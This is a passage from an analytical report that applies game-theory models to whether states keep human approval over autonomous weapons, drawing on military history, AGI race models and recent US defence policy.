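The motive of gain depends on what a government wants. Jervis notes that a military advantage tempts a state less if it can't use it to get something it values, such as territory it wants to hold. Autonomous weapons may also make aggression politically easier at home. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a nation could use them to attack without endangering its own soldiers, and so face less domestic scrutiny. Remotely piloted weapons offer the same advantage, but they need operators and the enemy can jam them. A government with no plans to attack anyone gains little from these advantages, while an expansionist one may gain a great deal. The same weapon could therefore put two cautious neighbours in a stag hunt but give an aggressive state a strong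 reason to automate.

A rival's g may be small now but large after an election, a coup or a technical breakthrough. Jervis warned that leaders can't bind themselves or their successors, however sincerely they support the status quo today. A state that takes years to develop its own autonomous weapons has to guess what its rival will want by then, so it can reasonably trust that rival less.

### Telling defence from attack

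In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. If attack is easier and the weapons look alike, even peaceful states arm as aggressors would, a situation he called "doubly dangerous". If defence is easier and the weapons look different, a state can protect itself without alarming others.

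It isn't clear whether autonomous weapons favour offence or defence, and early impressions can mislead. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, some analysts concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a tank worth half a million. Jervis reports that closer study cast doubt on this and left no firm judgement either way. The same caution applies to the similar conclusion that analysts might draw today from cheap drones that destroy expensive vehicles.

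Delegates at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was impossible, because whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive and others clearly defensive, even if there was no fine line between the two. A committee of military experts agreed that weapons unable to move under their own power could only be used to defend a state's territory. Most nations also accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack.

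By these standards, an automatic gun fixed at the edge of an air base is defensive, and a drone that flies 100 miles and searches for targets is not. A state that can see that its rival has automated only base defences loses little and has no new reason to expect an attack. In the stag hunt, its estimate of the probability that the rival will show restraint with other weapons can stay above 2/3. If the state can't tell what the rival has automated, the same defensive step may push that estimate below 2/3.

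But defences can also support an attack. Jervis notes that Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. Mobile automatic air defence could do the same for an army today. Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm American merchant ships only with guns at the stern, a visible limit meant to keep them from starting a fight. Human approval of a drone's shots isn't visible in this way, because it depends on software and procedure. Outsiders can often observe a weapon's range and mobility, but these don't show whether a person approves each shot.

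### Disputes over which game applies

Writers on autonomous weapons often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma without comparing g with c. Modern Diplomacy's *The Prisoner’s Dilemma of AI Militarism* (2025) explains that all states would be better off limiting these weapons but that none trusts the others to go first. That describes a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma a state would automate even if it trusted the others completely.

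The 2015 open letter by AI and robotics researchers, quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, is also compatible with either game. The signatories predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global race would be "virtually inevitable". If they were right, l exceeds c + e for the states that would follow. But the prediction doesn't show that any power would gain by pushing ahead first.

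*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, also presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. A fictional defence minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment. The minister does best by deploying alone and worst by limiting alone. But an AI model wrote the scenario to fit a prisoner's dilemma, so it isn't evidence about real payoffs.

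The way they sorted the risks beforehand is more informative. They had the same model, GPT-5.1, match a catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks to six classic games. It classified 604 as involving strategic choices by several actors and matched those to an average of three games each. The instructions encouraged generous matching, so the average doesn't show how often each game occurs. But it does suggest that a verbal description of a risk is seldom enough to determine which game the players are in.

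The most detailed argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most or all of the thinking behind economic and military work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. Exactly one country develops AGI first and wins the larger prize. A country that accelerates alone improves its odds of being first. If either accelerates, both face the same expected harm from catastrophe.

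Suppose, again with invented numbers, that first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone still has a 1 in 4 chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, which is worth a quarter of the 8-point difference, or 2 points. If the shared cost is 1, accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 4, holding back is the best reply to holding back, and accelerating is still the best reply to accelerating. Abraham and colleagues, whose title names only one of the two possible results, call this second case a coordination game, and this report calls it a stag hunt.

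Chicken and dominant restraint cannot arise here because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates loses 2 points of expected prize and still bears the shared catastrophe risk. In the symbols of the weapons model, g is 2, c is the shared cost, l is 2 + c, and e is zero. Since l always exceeds c + e, a country always does better by matching an accelerating rival.

Autonomous weapons are different. If a rival's drones shoot down the rival's own aircraft, a state that kept human approval loses none. Restraint spares a state those accidents and may also prevent escalation between automated forces. A weapons race could therefore be a game of Chicken, or one in which restraint is the dominant strategy. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one, which is the extra danger e represents. Their race also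 ends when somebody wins, whereas a military advantage in drones may last only until the enemy copies or counters it. Their main comparison, between the advantages and disadvantages of moving first, still applies to weapons.

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a more hopeful conclusion from almost the same structure. It answers a commentator, Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't stop an AGI race unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, whoever builds a superintelligent AI first either dominates the other side or loses control of it, and losing control ruins everyone. If neither side builds, nothing changes. Building alone stops being attractive once the chance of losing control passes a crossover point:

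crossover = value of winning / (value of winning + harm of catastrophe)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is only 10 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that point and a stag hunt above it. One reader objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, which would put the crossover at 50 per cent.

The essay is right that a stag hunt makes an agreement feasible, but just above the crossover the agreement would be fragile. With the same nine-to-one ratio and an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state would have to be about 90 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. At a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, that threshold falls to about 44 per cent. Two governments in a stag hunt could therefore both prefer a pause and still race because they weren't sure enough of each other's restraint.

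This reason for hope is much weaker for autonomous weapons. In the essay, restraint becomes an equilibrium because building alone may destroy the builder. A state that lets its drones choose which trucks to attack risks friendly fire, civilian deaths and disgrace, but there is very little risk that it destroys itself. The worst danger, escalation between two automated forces, mostly belongs in e, which doesn't reduce the temptation to automate first. A weapon that could start a war by mistake even against a restrained rival would be an exception, because that risk would count towards c and might make restraint an equilibrium.

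The essay also separates building nuclear weapons from using them, a distinction that is more helpful for autonomous weapons. In its example, a state loses 1 point by building, but a state that builds alone takes 2 points from the other side, which makes building a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is a stag hunt, because a first strike brings retaliation but being struck first is even worse. A state can likewise build drones that can attack without approval and keep that mode switched off, so both sides might acquire the capability and still not use it. But nuclear restraint depends on the threat of devastating retaliation. Switching a drone to automatic mode carries no such penalty, so the parallel supports restraint only where some comparable penalty exists.

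Others working on advanced AI have reached similar results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the argument that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms racing towards dangerous capabilities. In the model, racing is an equilibrium when the shared hazard is low, and evenly matched firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. These results all depend on a danger that both sides share, so they apply less to weapons whose errors mainly harm one side.

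*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the AI arms race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by a "rivalry coefficient". Because safety work slows capability growth, each country does only the minimum, which is less than would be best for both.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the security formula alone, which has no term for accidents or misaligned AI. Suppose cutting safety adds 1 unit of capability and the rivalry coefficient is 0.5. A country that cuts safety alone gains 1, and if both cut it, each gains 0.5. Both prefer that to mutual caution, so the game is Deadlock. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the coefficient is above 1. At 2, each country loses 1 if both cut safety. At 1 or below, safety falls below the joint optimum only if that optimum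 accounts for harm the security formula omits. Catalini and colleagues discuss such harm elsewhere in the paper, as something that those who deploy unverified AI impose on everyone else.

A high rivalry coefficient is plausible in war, where one army's gain is often the other's loss. But leaving accidents out of the formula amounts to setting c at zero, which guarantees that a state gains by automating alone. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that accidents can harm a force's own side. The formula may still describe how governments behave if, as Catalini and colleagues suggest, defeat feels immediate and the dangers of AI feel remote.

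*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to competing firms, and finds that more competition among them generally raises investment in safety. The firms bear some of the costs of unsafe AI, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model. An army that buys autonomous weapons has a similar reason to pay for protection against friendly fire. It has less reason to pay for the safety of foreign civilians, unless its government expects to be held accountable for their deaths.

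## Can one state keep human oversight when its rival drops it?

A state can keep human oversight after its rival drops it if dropping it too would hurt more than facing a faster rival. In the model, this means the speed loss l must be smaller than c + e, where c is the harm to the state from its own automation and e is the further harm when both states automate. The earlier examples assumed the same harms for both states. Real states differ, because an accident that could bring down one government might get little news coverage under another.

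### A game with unequal costs

Suppose the first state values oversight and its own cost is c = 6, while its rival's is c = 1. For both states, g = 4, l = 5 and e = 1. These numbers are invented. The table lists the first state's payoff first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **First state automates** | −2, −5 | −7, −2 |

The rival does better by dropping oversight whatever the first state does, getting 3 rather than 0 if the first state keeps oversight and −2 rather than −5 if it doesn't. The first state does better by keeping oversight in either case, getting 0 rather than −2 if the rival keeps it too and −5 rather than −7 if the rival drops it. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for the first state to keep oversight while its rival drops it. This outcome requires no trust or treaty, but it leaves the first state with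 −5 and gives the rival 3, its best possible result.

If l rises to 8, the first state loses 8 points by showing restraint against an automated rival and 7 by automating, so it automates too. Its payoff falls from −5 to −7, and the rival's falls from 3 to −2. The rival would have done better with an advantage small enough for the first state to tolerate without automating, though an army at war is unlikely to hold back its own weapons for that reason.

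The tipping point is l = c + e = 7. The joint cost e didn't reduce the temptation to automate first, but it does help a state keep human oversight after its rival has automated, because following the rival would create the encounter between two automated forces that e measures.

A state may also drop human oversight without any change in its rival's weapons. If a new government cares less about unlawful harm and c falls from 6 to 3, the tipping point drops to 4, and an l of 5 is enough to make the state automate. A long war could raise l, because heavy losses make any disadvantage harder to bear, and lower c, because the public may become more forgiving of accidents. Restraint in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that a state would keep human oversight through a long war.

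For the United States, c includes damage to its alliances. In his letter to Hegseth about the planned rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Gallego warned that friendly fire or civilian deaths could lead host countries to withdraw basing or overflight rights. An enemy might trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. A state with few foreign bases has less of this access to lose.

Lowering l makes oversight safer to keep, but it can also remove a threat that might have restrained the rival. At l = 8 the first state would match whatever the rival did, so a rival that had to choose first, openly and irreversibly, would restrain and get 0 instead of −2. At l = 5 the rival knows that the first state will never automate, so it can automate without fear of being matched. But measures that protect the first state probably also reduce what the rival gains by automating. If they pushed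 the rival's g below its own cost of 1, the rival would restrain too.

### Lowering the speed loss

*Communications that survive jamming* keep the operator connected, so the weapon has less need to act alone. Ukraine's fibre-optic drones do this, but the cable adds weight, can snag, and limits the drone's range to the length of the spool. Satellite links reach much further but can make an army dependent on one supplier, as Ukraine found when Starshield restrictions grounded its missions. Extra radio bands and relay drones add protection but mean more equipment to buy and lose. None of these methods fully solves the problem over an ocean. War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical to the United States because it is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

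*Larger numbers* can make up for slower weapons. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple version of this trade-off in 1916. If every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, a side's fighting strength is its weapons' rate of destruction multiplied by the square of their number. A state whose rival's drones destroy targets twice as fast then needs about 1.41 times as many drones to match them. If the two sides must search for hidden targets, strength depends on the number of weapons rather than its square, and the state needs twice as many. Real battles fit these equations only loosely, so the equations give a sense of scale at best. The extra drones may be easier to obtain than the people to fly them, as the interceptor maker SkyFall has found.

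*Hardened forces* have more time to respond because they can survive a fast first attack. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. The drones carried small charges, so closed shelters would probably have saved some of the aircraft parked in the open. But shelters are expensive, and large bombers are hard to fit inside them. An army on the move can't take shelters with it, so it has to rely on dispersal, decoys and spare equipment.

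*Better operator interfaces* can save time without removing the decision. With Ukraine's one-click interceptor, for example, the operator only has to choose the target. Software can also give the operator a reason to stop. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. Targeting experts quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, suggest automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for human review. Such tools need development and testing, and simplifying approval also makes it easier to approve carelessly.

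*Autonomy confined to defence* against missiles and drones makes a rival's fast attacks less damaging. The model treats each type of weapon separately, so a state can automate a ship's guns and still require human approval for drones that hunt vehicles. Automated defences can cause accidents, as the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft show. Mobile defences can also protect an advancing army, so a rival may not see them as harmless.

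Some of the delay in defence comes from approving systems for use and has little to do with the operator who decides to fire. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed the fielding of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it aims to cut approval times for tested systems to days or weeks and to complete legal reviews within 10 days. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which carries the department's announcement, says some of these approvals used to take months. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. A base gains far more from getting its defences months earlier than from having an operator confirm a target five seconds faster.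 However, the memo allows interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and these could let faults through.

Officers may also impose delays that no rule requires. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said policy required a human to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that policy did not require this.

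### When approval becomes a formality

A state can lose oversight without deciding to automate. Officers may start by approving each shot, then approve whole missions as targets multiply, and eventually approve whatever the software proposes because they don't have time to check it.

Approving a mission can still be a serious decision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the United States requires someone to judge the conditions in which the weapon will be used and decide to launch it, but not to approve each attack that follows. That first judgment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches, because traffic moves and civilians return.

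Software can also make the important choices before an officer is asked to approve a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. An officer who sees only the targets and evidence the software has selected can reject a proposal but has little basis for doing so.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they sometimes followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

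Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to war. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a military setting. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training might therefore help, but the participants were members of the public answering a survey, without the fear and fatigue of combat.

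The best-known figure for review times comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with anonymous intelligence officers about Lavender, software that they said marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The magazine's sources put the software's error rate at about 10 per cent. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examine each target independently.

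If the officer's account is right, one person working at that speed could review 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them misidentified. Catching half of those errors would still leave about nine. But the 20 seconds alone don't prove that the review was meaningless. They may be enough to confirm that a shape on a screen is a tank, but not to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group. It also matters whether someone else had already checked that, and the officers and the military disagree about whether anyone had.

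In the model, a formal sign-off serves the state poorly. The state still loses some time on every target, so it bears part of l, and it suffers many of the accidents and unlawful deaths counted in c. Officials may then conclude that the human adds nothing and drop the approval. Restoring real oversight, at half an hour per target, would take 90 hours of an officer's time for those 180 targets instead of one hour.

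### Policy and practice in the United States

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. As far as news coverage shows, the Pentagon had published no revision by 2 December, so the 2023 text remained the latest public version. It may have issued a new one privately. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

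The memorandum justifies faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It names no country and gives no evidence. Even if the claim is true and a rival has automated, automation is the best reply only if the loss from restraint exceeds c + e.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor on the loop could meet that standard without approving any attack in advance.

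NSPM-11's provisions on suppliers may also make automation politically easier. The AI company Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon after insisting that its technology wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and Hegseth then moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on and, subject to limited waivers, to end contracts with firms whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. A supplier's refusal is one of the costs in c, and these measures reduce that cost. They don't prove that the government intends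 to automate, since a government committed to human approval would also want to prevent a contractor from switching off its tools during a war.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". But it also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what their forces attack.

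A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well be accurate today. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it also found no direct Pentagon statement that it hadn't. The official's statement offers less assurance about future practice, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop, so the department could change its practice without violating the directive.

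The Autonomous Warfare Command is evidence of urgency more than of a decision to remove people. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced it to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment. "Autonomous" is used loosely here, since a command for unmanned systems can buy thousands of drones whose pilots approve every shot. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which the National Law Review described as still a concept. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to name its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

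The team's method for choosing weapons could matter more than the command's name. In a letter of 19 October, its leaders promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems it expanded or cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Such tests could expose unreliable weapons early. But if the judges focus on hits and speed and give little weight to wrongful attacks, they will measure g more accurately than c, and weapons that skip human approval will look better than they are.

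Some evidence suggests that checks inside the Pentagon are weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February. The sample is too small to represent all the projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage or weren't weapons. But people need to know how a weapon behaves to judge whether to launch it, and these gaps make that harder.

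In January, Hegseth defended the emphasis on speed by saying that the risks to national security of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". By alignment he meant how closely AI does what people intend. Applied to weapons, this implies that l exceeds c + e. That could be true for missile defence but false for strikes on fixed targets, so it is a poor basis for a policy covering both.

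There is an American case that faster fielding is compatible with human judgment. War on the Rocks notes that existing conventional weapons also lack continuous human oversight, and argues that the important decision comes before launch. A crew may be unable to recall a missile, but people still regard the attack as a human decision. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as requiring systems that remain controllable, with clear lines of accountability. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he isn't very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability, though he wants Congress to write the human role into law.

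This argument is strongest for a brief attack in a small area that a commander understands. It is weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, because the comparison with a missile holds only if the crew chose the target. The model counts such a weapon as automation, even if a careful officer approved the mission. The United States could therefore automate and still sincerely say that it had preserved human judgment.

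### China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

At the Geneva talks in 2018, China supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. It described these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very few. To fit the description, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and learn to exceed human expectations, among other things. The ban would not cover a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch. China has displayed drone swarms, but the displays don't show whether a person would approve each attack in war. Outsiders know little about Chinese practice because there is no recent major war to judge by.

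Russia has opposed binding rules. In September 2026, American and Russian delegates in Geneva removed from a draft text a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report. The removal shows that both governments wanted to avoid an obligation, but not how either uses its weapons. The best evidence on practice is still the V2U drone, but the crew's orders can't be determined from its wreckage. Russia doesn't clearly fit the role of the rival with c = 1, because a drone that attacks Russian troops by mistake harms Moscow too.

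Israel has told the Geneva talks that human judgment enters at every stage, from a weapon's design and testing to the decision to use it. Its practice varies with the target. The Harpy can attack without an operator's approval, but it hunts radar transmitters, which are fairly easy to tell from civilian objects. In Gaza, a person reportedly approved the targets that software proposed, but it is disputed whether that person checked them. Israel may therefore have automated openly where c was low and kept a person involved where c was high, though that person may not have had time to exercise oversight.

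Ukraine is the hardest test, because defeat could end its independence and Russia may already have automated some attacks. Ukrainian officials still say a person chooses the target, and most reported practice matches this. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb selected the final target groups on their screens, and each drone could then adjust its course after losing its signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate by itself. This suggests that a state under extreme pressure can keep a person involved if it finds other ways to reduce l, such as automating the steps after approval. But Ukrainian soldiers complain that AI targeting is unreliable, so Ukraine may be keeping people in charge mainly because the software isn't good enough yet.

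## Does repeated dealing make restraint stable?

A defence ministry can keep human approval this year and drop it next year, and it usually has some idea of what its rival has done. A state that gains by automating today may therefore lose later if its rival responds in kind. That prospect can make mutual restraint an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Two states now play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same invented payoffs. In each period, a state gets 2 if it automates alone, 0 if both restrain, −3 if both automate and −5 if only its rival automates.

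### Permanent retaliation

Suppose both states restrain as long as neither has ever automated, and automate forever once either has. A state that keeps to this rule gets 0 in every period, while a state that cheats gets 2 once and then −3 in every later period.

The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a loss of 3 points next period counts as 2.7 today, the same loss a period later counts as 2.43, and so on. All the later losses together come to 3δ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if they are at least as large as the gain of 2:

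3δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4. In general, the threshold is (g − c)/(g + e). Unlike in a single round, the joint cost e helps deter a state from automating first, because it makes retaliation more harmful. The threat to retaliate is also credible, since a state that expects its rival to automate does better by automating too.

The result depends on neither state knowing when the game will end. If both knew that the tenth period was the last, neither could punish cheating in that period, so both would automate. Nothing they did in the ninth period could then change the tenth, so they would automate in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people in practice don't start cheating until the last few rounds, which suggests that the argument assumes too much about how certain each player is of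 the other's reasoning. A treaty's expiry date doesn't end the game, because the two states will still have to deal with each other afterwards.

### The folk theorem

The *folk theorem* generalises this result. If players are patient enough, almost any possible outcome of the game can be an equilibrium, provided that it gives each player more than it could secure with everyone else against it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future. In the weapons game, a state can always secure −3 by automating, so any pattern of play that gives both states a better average than −3 can last if they are patient enough.

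Mutual restraint is one such pattern, but many others are much worse. At δ = 0.9, for example, one state can automate every second period while the other always restrains. The automating state averages 1 point a period and the other averages −2.5. The exploited state accepts this because the alternative is −3 in every period. It is also an equilibrium for both states to automate in every period, whatever has happened before.

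Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that the theory of repeated games rules out almost no behaviour over any limited period. Ten years of mutual automation would therefore not prove that restraint was impossible. The folk theorem implies that restraint between two patient governments could last, but it does not show how they could reach it once both have automated.

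### Hidden cheating

Retaliation can begin only after someone notices the cheating, and until then the cheater collects 2 points every period. If cheating stays hidden for four periods, the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.4, so δ must be at least about 0.80. In general, a state must value payoffs in the period when retaliation starts at least 40 per cent as much as present payoffs. A state with δ = 0.9 is deterred even if it could cheat unseen for eight periods, while a state with δ = 0.6 is not deterred if it could do so for two.

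A slow response is as harmful as slow detection. A state that discovers cheating at once but needs four years to field its own automated weapons gives the cheater four years of gains. It could respond faster by keeping an automatic mode installed but switched off, but this would also let it cheat faster.

A cheater usually can't know how long it will stay hidden. Suppose instead that the rival detects cheating with probability q in each period. Cheating for one period gains 2 points and brings a chance q of losing 3δ/(1 − δ), so it doesn't pay if:

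q ≥ 2(1 − δ) / (3δ)

The minimum q is 0.07 at δ = 0.9 and 0.44 at δ = 0.6. A 7 per cent chance of detection in each period is enough to deter a patient state because the punishment never ends. A cheater would then stay hidden for more than 13 periods on average, whereas a delay known in advance deters the same state only if it lasts no more than eight. A state that might be caught next month can't count on any safe gains, so unpredictable checks deter more than their average speed suggests. Whether inspectors could achieve even a 7 per cent chance of detecting a change in a weapon's software is a separate problem.

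A low chance of detection can deter cheating but offers little protection if deterrence fails. Gan (2026) makes this point in *Agreements Have a Clock* about a different agreement, a pause in advanced AI development between two countries. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of detection in time to respond is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

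### A decisive first advantage

The threat of retaliation does not deter cheating if the victim will already have lost the war. Suppose that automating alone may defeat the rival outright, and that the winner then collects its 2 points every period without fear of retaliation. A state with δ = 0.6 should cheat if it puts the chance of victory above 33 per cent. At δ = 0.9, the threshold is 56 per cent. Further patience raises it little, because a more patient state also puts more value on a permanent victory. Even a state that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat at any chance above 60 per cent.

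Few weapons in use today look decisive in this sense. Better drone guidance has raised hit rates in Ukraine without ending the war. A large swarm that could destroy an air force on the ground might be different, and a government's belief that it would win is enough to undermine restraint.

### War and short horizons

δ also covers the chance that the game continues at all. A leader may give next year's payoffs a weight of 0.9 in peacetime. If a war then leaves the government with only a 40 per cent chance of surviving the year, the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, just below the threshold of 0.4. Cheating becomes worthwhile although the weapons and the rival's threat to retaliate are the same as before. An agreement that held through years of peace could therefore collapse within months of a lost battle.

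### Technology that changes the payoffs

The threshold of 0.4 holds only if g stays at 4. If better software doubled g to 8, with the other values unchanged, the threshold would rise to 0.67. At g = 16 it would be 0.82. If both states could foresee the year when restraint would stop being worthwhile, they would have less reason to hold back the year before, and the agreement could unravel backwards as it does when the last period is known. Governments can't predict exactly when such a change will come, which makes a complete collapse less likely.

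In Gan's model, an agreement to pause AI development weakens over time. Both countries stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme advances faster the later it starts. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. Two years in, it would need less than six. Its rival therefore has to detect cheating sooner, and monitoring eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. This happens after 18.9 months in the main example, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose the model's inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the dates.

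Restraint could become less stable as arsenals grow. Two states that keep human approval can still buy more drones, and the more drones a state owns, the more it gains by switching off approval in all of them at once. Technology can also help restraint, for instance if cheap interceptors make a sudden drone attack less effective.

### False alarms and forgiveness

The analysis so far has assumed that states retaliate only against real cheating. But if a drone loses its link and hits the wrong vehicle, the attack may look as if nobody approved it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in each period of a false alarm that both states believe. If retaliation is permanent, restraint has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 periods. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to protect an agreement that may collapse anyway. At δ = 0.9, deterring real cheating would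 require a 16 per cent chance of detecting it, up from 7 per cent without false alarms.

Restraint can survive uncertain evidence of cheating. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes even if they see only noisy signs of what the others did. Their central condition is that cheating by one player must leave a different pattern of evidence from cheating by another. Suppose collisions between two states' drone patrols became equally common whichever state dropped human approval. Those collisions wouldn't meet the condition, because they couldn't be used to tell which state to punish.

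Forgiving strategies limit the harm from mistakes. In the best known, *tit for tat*, a state restrains in the first period and then copies its rival's last move. Against this strategy, a state that cheats once gains 2 points but loses 5 in the next period, when it restrains again and the rival automates. With these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile at δ = 0.4, the same threshold as under permanent retaliation. Under tit for tat, however, a state that has cheated can restore mutual restraint by accepting one period of punishment.

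Tit for tat still handles mistakes badly. After one false alarm, the two states take turns punishing each other until another error interrupts the cycle. If errors keep happening, however rarely, each state's long-run average approaches −1.5, which is better than the −3 of permanent retaliation but well below 0. The threat to retaliate is also less credible when δ is above 0.4, because a state that expects retaliation to set off such a cycle would do better to let the first offence pass.

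A more generous version forgives some violations at random, so cycles of retaliation soon stop. But at δ = 0.9, a state must still punish at least 44 per cent of apparent violations, or the 2-point gain from a violation becomes worth the risk. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit for tat famous in the early 1980s, when it won two tournaments between computer programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it came sixth of 21 in a later tournament where each move had a 10 per cent chance of error. One of the programs that beat it punished only after two violations in a row. Those programs could lose a round and keep playing, but a state can safely forgive only if it would survive being wrong, which depends on how large l is.

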